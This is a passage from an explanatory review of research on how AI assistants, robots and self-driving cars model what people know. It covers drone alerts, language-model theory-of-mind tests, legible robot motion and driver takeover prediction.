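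Their schedules give some reason to doubt that brevity was the main cause. In the well-briefed scenes, the planner gave 15 short spoken alerts and 11 full ones, and people gained little. In the poorly briefed scenes, where they gained most, it gave only 6 short alerts and 17 full ones. Seven of those ten scenes had no short spoken alert. As in the second scene in the table, the planner mostly left out what people already knew and described the rest in full.

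The study did not compare the planner with an assistant that knows what was in the briefing but always speaks in full. If that assistant put unbriefed problems first, it would have had time to name 29 of the 34 in the study. The planner covered 32 and the baseline 13. Most of the planner's advantage in covering unbriefed problems could therefore have been achieved without shortening any alerts.

An assistant of this kind might not do quite as well. Short alerts let the planner cover every unbriefed problem in three of the busier scenes, and remind people of problems they already knew about. Short alerts would probably matter more in a control room where a dozen things go wrong at once. But people found individual problems more reliably after full alerts, which could make up for covering slightly fewer problems.

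Testing this would require a third group of participants in the same 20 scenes. If this group caught as many problems as the planner's group, designers of similar systems could keep the model of what the operator knows but drop the short alerts, to avoid the risk that someone fills in the missing information wrongly.

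## Do large language models make explicit models of the listener unnecessary?

The DroneWorld study compared the planner with an assistant that ignored what the operator knew. It did not test a general-purpose language model, which many designers would now try first. Designers could give the model the operator's briefing and the drones' readings, tell it how long each alert takes, and ask it what to say next. If this worked, nobody would have to write a list of alerts or a formula for the operator's beliefs.

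The case for explicit models is partly about trust, and Collins and colleagues would rather design cooperation into a machine than rely on training to produce it. Bingham (2026), in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, adds a practical reason. If a machine keeps an explicit record of what it and its partner have agreed to call things, someone can read it and correct any mistakes.

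The argument against explicit models starts from the difficulty of listing everything a speaker might have said or meant. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) point out that working out these possibilities can take grammar, common sense and knowledge of social conventions. Researchers can write a list for one experiment, but it won't cover the next setting. A language model can produce one for almost any setting.

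In their 2022 survey, Fried and colleagues objected that language models had little direct access to the context people rely on, such as visible surroundings and the effects of their own words. Models that accept images and long documents have weakened this objection, but they still have only the context a designer supplies. An assistant needs a record of what the operator has heard and looked at, whether or not it has an explicit model of the listener.

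### Do language models say too much?

Much of the evidence comes from a game in which one player repeatedly describes the same odd shapes to another. When two people play, they soon replace a description such as "lady facing right, diamond head" with a short name that both understand. Bingham reviews several studies in which vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) failed to do this. One study paired five models with each other, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found no shared names comparable to those that people form. In a 2025 study cited in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), vision-language models added unnecessary details and still often failed to identify the object.

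These results were partly due to the instructions. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) examines why models shortened their descriptions in some studies but not in others. Models shortened them when researchers explicitly and forcefully told them to use few words, but not when researchers asked them more gently to be concise but informative. In one of the earlier studies, models given the explicit instruction remained accurate.

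So a designer can probably make an assistant less wordy with a sentence in the prompt, but that doesn't give it the judgement the pragmatic planner is meant to have. In the wind and battery example, an instruction to use few words would shorten the wind alert even for the operator who wasn't expecting the wind.

Message length may also be the wrong concern. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) concludes that a message's content matters more than its length. In the study, a model sends messages to a "builder", another model with different information. The length of a message was only weakly related to whether the builder then made the correct move, and the shortest messages were not reliably worse than longer ones. Length mattered even less with the stronger of the two builders.

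Researchers can also use an explicit listener model to train a speaker model that then works without it. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, one model describes an object and a second model estimates where a human listener would look while searching for it. Training the first model with a reward based on this estimated gaze produced much better descriptions than training it only on whether the listener found the object.

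### Do they know what someone else believes?

In late 2025, a researcher told Stanford (2025) that AI systems "don't yet have a complete or consistent mental model" of their users. Tests published in 2026 show large differences between AI models.

One of these tests, in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examined the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what we know. An assistant with this bias might see that drone 3's battery is low and skip the warning. The researchers asked models which container a person would believe an object was in, and varied how much they told the models about its real location. GPT-5 was nearly perfect and showed no curse-of-knowledge bias. The older GPT-4o-mini gave the right container a probability of only 12–35%, and seemed to answer where the object could be instead of where the person thought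 it was.

Using this knowledge is harder than answering questions about it. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether language models can plan actions that give someone else a particular belief. GPT-5 did better than people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people.

The most demanding of these tests, and one of the most recent, comes from *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It covers nested beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. The paper points out that many questions of this kind have a shortcut. If all four people watched someone move the cake, and saw each other watching, the answer is where the cake went. In one popular benchmark, only 3 of the 120 questions with four layers of belief depended on four separate events.

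You et al. wrote 1,000 questions without this shortcut. Without extended reasoning, GPT-6 Sol answered 92% of questions about one person's belief correctly, while Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered between 60% and 73% correctly. On questions with four layers of belief, the four models averaged 20%, which extended reasoning raised to about 60%. People averaged 33% across all the questions, but they had to answer without rereading the stories.

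A drone assistant probably won't need four layers. It mostly has to track what the operator believes (one layer), and perhaps what the operator thinks a colleague knows (two). The best current models are good at tracking one layer, at least in written stories that state who saw what.

### Letting a language model propose and a listener model choose

A hybrid can use a language model for the open-ended part and an explicit model for the rest. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), researchers did this with a party game. A speaker sees a number on a scale, such as one from hot (0) to cold (100), and gives a short clue. For 75, the clue might be "early winter". The listener then guesses the number.

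The language model first proposes 32 clues. For each clue, it then takes the listener's side and estimates how likely a listener would be to guess the target. An RSA layer combines the two probabilities:

P(clue | target) ∝ P(model proposes clue | target) × P(listener guesses target | clue).

The same rule could rank alerts. Suppose a model generates "check the battery" with probability 0.7 and "drone 3 battery low" with probability 0.3, and an operator would understand them with probabilities 0.25 and 0.95. Multiplying the two probabilities for each alert gives 0.175 and 0.285. If the system chooses alerts in proportion to these products, it chooses the clearer one 62% of the time.

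The researchers tested clues from Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 100 problems. The table gives the average distance between the listener's guess and the target, so lower is better.

| Source of the clues | Human listeners | Qwen3 32B as listener |
|---|---|---|
| Model, answering directly | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| Model, answering directly, with RSA ranking | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| Model, reasoning step by step | 14.2 | 12.3 |
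| Model, reasoning step by step, with RSA ranking | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| People | 9.0 | 9.9 |

Ranking the clues helped real listeners more than asking the model to reason step by step did. Qwen understood the ranked clues better than human clues, but people understood human clues better, because the system had chosen clues that suited a listener like itself. The models' guesses also clustered much more tightly than people's, so a designer who used a language model to stand in for an operator would probably overestimate how surely the operator understands an alert.

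When the models were the listeners, RSA didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and the larger models were already close to human performance. The ranking assumed a typical listener and treated every clue as equally easy to say, so it didn't test d-RSA's additions of knowledge about a particular person and a limit on speaking time.

Tsvilodub and colleagues divide the work more finely in a framework called SAGE. Language models propose alternatives and evaluate them, for example by judging whether a description is true of an object, and ordinary program rules choose among them. In one task, SAGE had to describe a scene in a way that distinguished it from similar ones. It proposed several descriptions, checked which scenes each one fitted, and added detail until a description fitted only the target. With four or eight similar scenes, this worked better than a single request to the language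 model. A version of SAGE that stopped after the first round did worse than the single request, so adding explicit structure does not always help.

A second task used sentences such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". The roundabout wording suggests an unusual killing, since the speaker could have said "killed". SAGE picked the unusual reading about 80% of the time, while the language model alone almost never did. With the plain wording, though, the language model was nearly always right and SAGE was right only about 80% of the time.

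The language models were better at proposing than at evaluating. SAGE sometimes failed to recognise that its description already fitted only the target, and kept adding detail. Tsvilodub and colleagues ran these two tasks on GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. A current model might judge better. The weakness matters because RSA depends on this kind of evaluation.

### Letting a language model keep the records

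HopTrace, a method by You and colleagues for answering questions about nested beliefs, uses the language model differently. Suppose an operator and her deputy both see drone 3's battery at 60%, and later only the deputy sees it at 15%. The language model reads this account once and records each event, including the value, who learned it and who knew they had learned it. A short program then answers questions from the records. It takes the latest reading the deputy saw, 15%, as what the deputy believes, and the latest reading the deputy knows the operator saw, 60%, as what the deputy thinks the operator believes.

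The next table compares HopTrace with step-by-step prompting on 500 of the questions, averaged over the same four models.

| Layers of belief | Step-by-step prompting | HopTrace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% |
| 2 | 62% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 73% |
| 4 | 39% | 70% |
| 5 | 35% | 81% |

HopTrace's gains are large for deep questions and small for the ones an alerting assistant would ask. On one-layer questions, GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse with HopTrace (89%) than with step-by-step prompting (94%). On two-layer questions, another prompting method did as well as HopTrace on average.

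*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar idea to predicting what people will do. A world model is a system that predicts how a situation will change, and most cover only physical things. Fei and Zhao add beliefs, goals, emotions and social norms. In one of their examples, someone moves a woman's mug into a cabinet while she is looking away. A purely physical model would predict that she will look in the cabinet, but she will look where she left the mug.

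Their system, MENTIS, uses a language model in six stages:

1. It describes the scene as a set of physical facts and mental states.
2. It works out what the woman can see and know, leaving out the move to the cabinet.
3. It splits each action she might take into a physical part and an intended meaning.
4. It predicts how each action would change both the scene and people's mental states.
5. It scores each predicted outcome for whether the action fits her beliefs and goals, whether it is physically possible and whether it is socially appropriate.
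6. A fixed rule outside the language model picks the action with the highest score.

Fei and Zhao tested MENTIS on 448 short scenes in text, pictures or video. The task was to choose a person's most likely next action from six options. They used eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and scored them with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average score |
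|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.6 |
| Majority vote of six reasoned answers | 77.9 |
| Notes on the situation in ordinary prose, then an answer | 80.3 |
| Structured list of physical facts and mental states, then an answer | 82.6 |
| MENTIS | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

Every model did best with MENTIS. When Fei and Zhao removed the mental states, the average fell to 75.8, and when they removed the physical facts it fell to 71.4. They conclude that explicit mental modelling is necessary for predicting human decisions. The results better support the weaker claim that it helps, since models got most scenes right without it, and notes in ordinary prose produced a good part of the gain over step-by-step reasoning. The comparison with six votes also doesn't rule out that MENTIS benefits from extra computation, because MENTIS predicts physical and mental consequences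 for all six actions before scoring any.

The gain over a direct answer was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol (21 points) than for the much older GPT-4.1 (28 points). Better models may therefore benefit less from the scaffolding, although 21 points is still a large gain. MENTIS predicts what a character in a story will do, and nobody has yet shown that this makes it better at choosing what to tell a real person.

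### Which advantages of explicit models have researchers shown?

Language models have made hand-written lists of messages much less necessary, but a system still has to find out what a particular person knows. Writing that knowledge down seems to help even strong models in complicated situations. None of these studies tested a current language model in place of the DroneWorld planner, with the same briefing and the same limited speaking time, so it is unclear which would do better.

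The best-supported advantage of an explicit model is that people can inspect it. Fei and Zhao replaced the output of each MENTIS stage with a correct version to see which stage caused the most errors. Correcting the predicted outcomes of actions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 3.5 points, more than correcting any other stage. In a similar test by You and colleagues on 90 questions, HopTrace answered 73% correctly from records that language models had written and 100% from correct records, so all the errors came from how the language models read the story.

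People can also inspect a language model's written reasoning, but that reasoning can be irrelevant to the task. In *DialToM* (2026), models had to forecast a dialogue from a profile of someone's mental state. Researchers examined 50 of GPT-5's reasoning traces and found that 5 never engaged with the profile. In all of these studies, however, the researchers inspecting the records had the correct answers. The studies don't show that an operator or a safety reviewer would catch more mistakes by reading such records during real work.

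A fixed program is predictable in the narrow sense that it always gives the same answer from the same records. When You and colleagues had the language models apply the program's rules, accuracy fell by 20 points on average. Most of that loss came from two of the four models, while GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program. A predictable program also does not make its users predictable. The planner helped well-briefed people least, although Das and colleagues had expected it to help them most.

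The claim that explicit models need little data is harder to assess. HopTrace and MENTIS need no additional training, but both run on language models already trained on enormous amounts of text. d-RSA doesn't use a language model, because its designers wrote the alerts and a briefing supplied the operator's expectations. The best evidence for the claim is still the research Ho and Griffiths describe on choosing between gambles, which is a very different task from understanding an alert.

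HopTrace was faster than two methods that call the language model repeatedly. It used about 4,200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and took between 4 and 217 seconds per story, while they used about 86,000 and 165,000 tokens and took between 268 and 1,258 seconds. But the readings in DroneWorld changed every 2.25 seconds, so even four seconds would be too slow there unless the system could update its records a little at a time. Das and colleagues haven't shown that the pragmatic planner is fast enough either, since they prepared its alerts before the participants arrived.

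## What changes when communication leaves the screen?

A chat window makes communication easier in ways that don't depend on the quality of the assistant. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares media in terms of grounding, the process by which people make sure they understand each other well enough for their purpose. It lists eight properties that a medium can have. Email and letters have two that face-to-face conversation lacks: the reader can reread a message, and the writer can revise it before sending it. Face-to-face conversation has the other six, which include sharing the same surroundings, seeing each other and hearing each word as it is spoken.

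Chatting with an AI system is more like email than conversation in this respect. The table shows what a driver or surgeon loses and what a model of the listener would have to include to make up for it.

| In a chat window | On a road or in an operating room | What the model has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reread | Speech fades at once | How long the message takes to say |
| A record of every message | No record, and noise may cover a word | The chance that the person heard it |
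| A user who is looking at the message | Eyes on the traffic or the patient | Where the person is looking |
| Mistakes that the user can usually undo | Mistakes that may be permanent | The deadline for acting |

These additions affect each other. Suppose a driver must brake within 6 seconds and needs 2 seconds to react, so any warning has to end within 4 seconds. In the noisy car, the driver has a 70% chance of hearing any one message. There is time for either one 4-second warning that explains the hazard or a 2-second warning given twice. If the two chances are independent, repeating the short warning raises the chance that the driver hears it at least once to 1 − 0.3² = 91%. The better choice depends on whether the driver would understand the short warning. d-RSA accounts for an alert's length but assumes that the operator hears every word.

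When people speak, they have habits that make up for the lack of a written record. Clark and Brennan describe calls to British directory enquiries, in which operators split long telephone numbers into groups and customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. A spoken assistant could ask for the same confirmation, though this would take longer.

A robot can also display a transcript of what it hears. *Public speech recognition transcripts as a configuring parameter* (2025) describes an exchange in which a man asks a robot what its job is, and its screen shows that it has misheard the last word. He turns away when the robot has said only "I heard", and his companion asks again with longer pauses between the words. The two people noticed the mistake before the robot's spoken answer could reveal it, but only because they were looking at the screen.

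The most important change may be that mistakes become harder to undo. Rachman, Lemon and Brady point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* (2026) that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. A chatbot user can ask again after most errors, but a single wrong movement by a robot in a hospital could kill someone.

### Speech

Speech reaches people whose eyes are busy, but they can follow only one message at a time. In DroneWorld, full alerts about early problems left no time to report later ones. Silence can also cause problems because, as Clark and Brennan note, listeners read meaning into even brief delays and may mistake a pause in the middle of a turn for its end.

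An assistant has to decide whether to speak. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), 12 people worked with an agent in a simulated household. They rated it more appropriate, useful, efficient and trustworthy when it spoke only if it judged a message worthwhile than when it spoke before every action or not at all. The sample is very small, but the result fits the idea that talking too much and talking too little both do harm.

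Speaking without being asked doesn't always help. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people tried to solve an escape room with a humanoid robot. One version answered only when addressed. The other listened continuously, contributed unprompted and occasionally restarted the conversation. People interacted much more with the second version but did not succeed more often. The success rate was higher with the robot that waited (93%), though the study reports this only as a descriptive difference. People who had used language models before also solved the early puzzles faster with the robot that waited. They may have known what to ask for, in which case unrequested help would mostly have interrupted them.

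### Movement as a message

People draw conclusions from a robot's movements whether or not its designers intended them to. When a robot arm reaches towards two cups close together, someone working beside it will try to guess which one it will pick up.

Dragan and Srinivasa distinguish two ways to plan this reach in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014). Predictable motion follows the path that an observer who knows the goal would expect, usually the direct one. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. The direct paths to the two cups look almost the same at first, so a legible reach bends away from the wrong cup.

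The observer in their model uses inverse planning. If the robot started at S and has reached Q, the probability of each possible goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) × P(G).

V_G is the cost of the lowest-cost route to G from a given point, and P(G) is the observer's prior. The difference V_G(S) − V_G(Q) measures how much closer to G the robot has come. The cost of the path it has already taken is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.

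Suppose that cost is distance, that both cups are 10 units from the start, and that the observer considers them equally likely to be the robot's target. The actual target is the cup on the right.

| Path so far | Distance to right cup | Distance to left cup | Probability of right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units, straight towards the right cup | 7.0 | 7.2 | 55% |
| 3.5 units, bending away from the left cup | 7.5 | 8.4 | 71% |

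The bent path is 11 units long, 10% longer than the direct one. Like a full alert, it takes more time but makes a misunderstanding less likely.

To plan a whole movement, the robot looks for the path with the highest legibility score, a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal:

legibility = sum of f(t) × P(true goal | path up to t) / sum of f(t).

The weight f(t) is larger for earlier moments, because the goal becomes obvious by the end however the robot moves.

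Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a person. Some participants had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guesses would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small. One difficulty is that the formula requires the path people expect as an input. When the researchers asked five more people how the two-armed robot would reach for the object, each described a different path.

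Exaggeration also stops helping after a point. In a second study, with 297 viewers, legibility rose with moderate exaggeration and then levelled off. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. When the exaggeration was extreme rather than moderate, they were less confident about the robot's goal and more inclined to think it was heading for neither object.

Working next to a robot is harder than watching a video. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one it was fetching and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. They didn't finish the order significantly sooner, partly because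 some of them looked back at the robot to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well. Twelve of the 18 people preferred the legible motion.

### Gesture, gaze and touch

In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a person settles what "this flower" means by pointing at one and asking, "You mean this one?" Looking at an object or touching it can also show which one is meant. The listener can use these signals too, so a robot that sees where its partner points or looks can check whether the partner has understood. Dragan and Srinivasa report that their formula also works for planning a robot's pointing gestures.

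In *Visual Proactivity* (2026), a robot used visible cues, without speech, to guide people towards the action it intended during a handover task. This made the collaboration more efficient, but it means a gesture can steer a person's choice as well as inform it.

Visible signals only work if the person sees them and knows what they mean. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested ways for a mobile robot to signal, for example, that it was about to turn or was stuck. People found signals that combined several channels clearer than lights alone. They also found the signals, especially the lights, less clear in person than online. Results from online videos, including those for legible motion, may therefore somewhat overstate how clearly robots communicate in person.

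Vibration can reach someone who is looking elsewhere and can't hear, which is why some cars shake the steering wheel when the driver drifts out of the lane. But vibration carries so little detail that it is an extreme case of an underspecified message. It should work best when the situation leaves only one likely meaning.

Touch needs more explanation when the robot itself is about to touch someone. *CoRI* (2025) presents a method meant to help robots that move around a person's body explain their overall intention, how they will move and what the person should do. The scripted speech that researchers often use as a comparison names only the body part the robot is moving towards.

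### Information projected into view

Augmented reality adds computer graphics to a person's view of their real surroundings, often through a headset. In *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, Luebbers (2024) argues that this spares people from turning to a separate screen. A graphic's position also conveys information, so a battery symbol that hovers over drone 3 doesn't have to include the drone's number.

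Augmented reality brings back some of what speech loses, because graphics can stay in view and several can appear at once. Graphics can also hide part of the scene or distract from it, so a model of the person's attention would still be useful. People may also see a graphic and not act on it. One study in Luebbers's thesis is about people who failed to respect areas of a shared workspace that a headset had marked as the robot's.

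### Robots that model their partner

MIRROR, an assistant from the National University of Singapore, comes closest to the original proposal because it selects what to tell a particular person. AI Singapore's *Creating robots that are clever communicators* explains that the assistant uses its own decision-making as a first model of the human and learns only how the human differs from it, which takes less data than learning a model from scratch. Twenty-one volunteers drove a simulated car through fog with spoken and visual help from MIRROR and had fewer collisions. AI Singapore funded the project, so its article is not an independent assessment.

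Researchers who design legible motion usually assume that the observer stands still and pays full attention. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied people walking towards the robot. Their formula divides each cost by a number λ that represents inattention. In the cup example, an observer with λ = 1 would give the right cup a probability of 71% after seeing the bent path, but one with λ = 3 would give it only 57%.

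In the first study, 45 people repeatedly met a robot head-on in a corridor two metres wide. The table shows how long before their closest approach the person and robot were reliably on course to pass at a comfortable distance, and people's ratings of the robot's competence on a scale from 1 to 9.

| What the robot did | Passing settled | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Only avoided collisions | 0.28 seconds before | 5.05 |
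| Signalled its destination | 0.08 seconds before | 4.62 |
| Signalled a fixed passing side | 1.22 seconds before | 5.05 |
| Signalled the side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 seconds before | 5.66 |
| Reinforced whichever passing side was emerging | 1.63 seconds before | 5.75 |

Signalling the robot's destination was no better than sending no signal. Everyone could see that the robot was going to the other end of the corridor, but they needed to know which side it would take. People rated the two versions that adapted to them as more competent than the rest. But these versions also made way for people, so Goyal and colleagues could not fully separate the benefit of a clear signal from the benefit of making way.

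In the second study, 45 other people walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings no longer differed significantly between the robots, but they still settled on a side sooner with the two adaptive versions (1.78 and 2.35 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 for plain avoidance). The signals seem to have helped people who barely noticed them, so the benefit would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone. The robot did not adjust λ for distracted people; Goyal and colleagues leave that for later work.

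A robot can also use movement to show what it has inferred its partner wants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) presents a robot arm for people with motor impairments, who steer it with a joystick while it infers which object they want. When two objects are close together, ordinary assistance doesn't reveal which one the robot has inferred, so the person keeps steering to be safe. This arm favours movements that would make sense for the inferred object but not for the other. It takes more control when it is confident and near the object, and otherwise leaves more to the person.

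In a simulation, 20 people felt halfway through that the robot had understood them in 38% of trials with ordinary help, and in 96% or 99% of trials with legible help, depending on how strong the help was. Another 15 people used a real robot arm. Their steering effort fell by 27%, but the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9).

In the simulation, some participants found the strongest clarity setting too assertive and preferred the moderate one. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident in the wrong goal, but they warn that the person could then find that goal harder to override.

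### What is better off the screen, and what is only expected to be?

The best-supported benefit is that clear movement helps people coordinate with a robot sooner when its intention would otherwise be ambiguous. Separate teams found this at a table and in a corridor. There is less evidence that clear movement saves time overall. The tea orders took about as long as before, and the joystick task took longer.

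It is also unclear how much a robot gains by modelling the particular person. The tea robot used the same model of an observer for everyone and still helped. The corridor robots responded to each person's path but did not estimate what that person knew. MIRROR modelled the individual driver, but only in a simulator.

Das and colleagues expect such models to become more necessary off the screen, but none of these studies compared how much the same kind of model helps people at a screen and in a physical task. The machines in the physical tests also moved slowly, the corridor robot at 0.33 metres per second and the arm at no more than 5 centimetres per second, which gave people more time to correct a misunderstanding than they would have in a car.

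## What do models of human cognition do for self-driving cars?

A self-driving car has to deal with several kinds of people. A driver who is watching a film may have to take the wheel within seconds, so the car needs to estimate how ready that driver is. Pedestrians and other motorists aren't working with the car, and it has to predict their behaviour from a few seconds of movement. In a car without a driver, passengers can make requests but don't drive, and remote staff answer queries that the car sends when its confidence is low.

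What the car knows about a person in one of these roles may be useless in another. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that even if a car remembers someone's preferred driving style, it still has to find out whether that person is ready to drive now.

### The driver who may have to take over

Engineers grade automated driving by level. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes but the driver must supervise it. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver can do something else but must respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume control.

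In one of Feng's examples, a car approaching roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance could mean the driver has understood the scene or has merely done as the car asked. The answer could reflect readiness or just confidence in the car.

In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge readiness by what drivers do in the first seconds after taking over. Their 41 participants sat in a real car's cockpit inside a driving simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h towards roadworks that blocked its lane, and the driver had to take over, brake and move right into slower traffic. The takeover request came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds ahead of the roadworks. Until then, participants watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book.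 Each participant took over 32 times, and roughly 350 of the 1,312 takeovers ended in a collision.

The researchers built a simulated driver that tries to drive well but has three human limitations:

- **Noisy perception.** It misjudges the distance to other vehicles, and its errors grow with distance.
- **Looming aversion.** It treats anything that is rapidly getting closer as an urgent threat.
- **Delay.** Its steering and pedal movements take effect up to two seconds after it decides on them.

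The typical error in judging a distance r is

σ(r) = the smaller of √(σ₀² + (k × r)²) and σ_max,

where σ₀ is the error at close range, k sets how fast it grows and σ_max is the largest it can get. Suppose σ₀ is 0.5 metres and the error reaches its maximum of 3 metres at a distance of 150 metres. At 30 metres, the typical error is then about 0.8 metres.

The penalty for looming is

−c × tanh(1/τ),

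where τ is the estimated number of seconds until the car reaches the vehicle ahead, and c is how strongly the driver dislikes closing in on it. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty can't exceed c. For a driver with c = 5, the penalty is about 1.2 when the vehicle is four seconds away and 3.8 when it is one second away.

The simulated driver's beliefs about where other vehicles are can be wrong. The model updates them by combining each noisy observation with the previous estimate, giving more weight to the more reliable one. But Sun and colleagues do not model where the driver is looking or whether the driver has understood the takeover request. If the phone game slows a driver's response, the model can represent this only as noisier perception, a change in looming aversion or a longer delay.

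The simulated driver learned by reinforcement learning on artificial motorways, first for 50 million steps without the limitations and then for 50 million with them. In the second half, the researchers kept changing the strength of each limitation so one program could imitate many kinds of driver. They fitted it to a real person only after that person had taken over. At each step, the program tries 20 combinations of settings, simulates the last half-second of driving with each, and gives more weight to the combinations that best match what the person did. If someone brakes late, for example, combinations with a long delay gain weight. The program then simulates the next three seconds to predict whether the person will crash.

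Sun and colleagues tested these predictions on 200 of the takeovers that ended in a collision. The table shows how often each method gave enough warning.

| Method | At least 0.5 s before | At least 1 s before | At least 2 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driver fitted to the person | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated driver without human limitations | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Assuming every vehicle keeps its speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

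These are large differences, but every case in the test was a collision, so the results don't show how often the system would give false alarms. A system that warned constantly would have scored 100%. The researchers also did not compare the fitted driver with one that had fixed, average human limitations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting to the individual.

The researchers used eye-tracking to check whether the model's fitted settings reflected anything in the driver's mind. When the estimated perceptual noise was unusually high, the driver's gaze was also unusual more than 75% of the time on average. But any overlap in time counted as a match, and one criterion for unusual gaze covers about 35% of all moments by design, so many of these matches could be due to chance. About half of the periods of unusual gaze had no counterpart in the model.

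The team suggests that a car could use the estimates to choose how to help. It might show less on its displays when perception seems unreliable, or prepare the brakes when the driver is slow. The study shows that a car might predict a crash, but it did not test whether such help could prevent one, because no participant received it.

### Would a better takeover request help?

A driver's state is only part of what makes a takeover difficult. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a driving simulator take over because of either a pedestrian or a crash ahead. Before the takeover, participants held a conversation, did a memory task or had no other task. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the distraction did. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable when the hazard was a pedestrian, and faster and steadier when it was a crash.

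So a car that monitors only its driver may miss the main reason a takeover will go badly. A car can often observe the hazard more directly than the driver's thoughts, and it could request a takeover earlier when it detects a pedestrian whose movements are hard to predict.

Azimi and colleagues cite earlier research in which drivers took over from the car better when alerts adapted to their cognitive state, but don't say how much better. Feng considers it unresolved whether conversation with the car improves takeovers. In one test-track study, conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the reported analysis didn't establish whether they would have taken over better.

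Asking questions also takes time. Suppose a car has eight seconds before it reaches roadworks and asks the driver which lane is open. If the question and answer take four seconds, only four seconds remain to change lanes. Feng argues that a question is worth asking only if the answer will improve the car's decision enough to outweigh the lost time and attention. Das and colleagues' drone planner makes a similar trade-off when it chooses between a long and a short alert, but the car also has to decide what to do if the driver says nothing.

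Sun and colleagues also varied the takeover request. It was quiet or loud, came with or without on-screen text, and either said only "Please take over" or described the danger. Their simulated driver does not currently take the request as an input, though they suggest it should. The model can therefore estimate that a driver is slow to act, but not whether a clearer message would have helped.

### What the rules require

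UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane. The car may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds. These signs can include using the controls, blinking, and deliberate movements of the head or body. Otherwise the car must warn the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must first give the driver at least 10 seconds, except in an emergency.

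The European Union also requires new cars to warn drivers who look away from the road. The rule applied to new models from July 2024 and to all new cars from July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn the driver after they have looked down for about 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone.

Such rules can detect a driver who is asleep or looking at a phone, but they don't test whether the driver understands the traffic. Someone watching a film on the car's screen can blink and move their head often enough to count as available. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to taking over safely. A model of the driver could help assess that understanding, but regulators would need to know its false-alarm rate first.

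### Other road users: reaction time as accumulated surprise

Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, have published several models of how people drive, which describe what drivers expect to happen and what they do when something else happens.

Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, set out ways to measure how surprising a road user's behaviour is. The simplest, which comes from information theory, is

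surprise = −log P(what happened),

where P is the probability that the observer gave to the event beforehand. With natural logarithms, an event with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6.

The researchers got these probabilities from a machine-learning model trained on real traffic to predict where each vehicle will be over the next few seconds. They compared a vehicle's actual position with the prediction made a second or two earlier. They also devised a measure called Antithesis, which counts only evidence that something previously unexpected is becoming likely. They tried the measures on two events recorded by Waymo cars: a car suddenly cutting in, and a car braking abruptly in the middle of a right turn. Because the events were hand-picked, this demonstration doesn't show how reliably the measures would find surprising behaviour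 in ordinary traffic.

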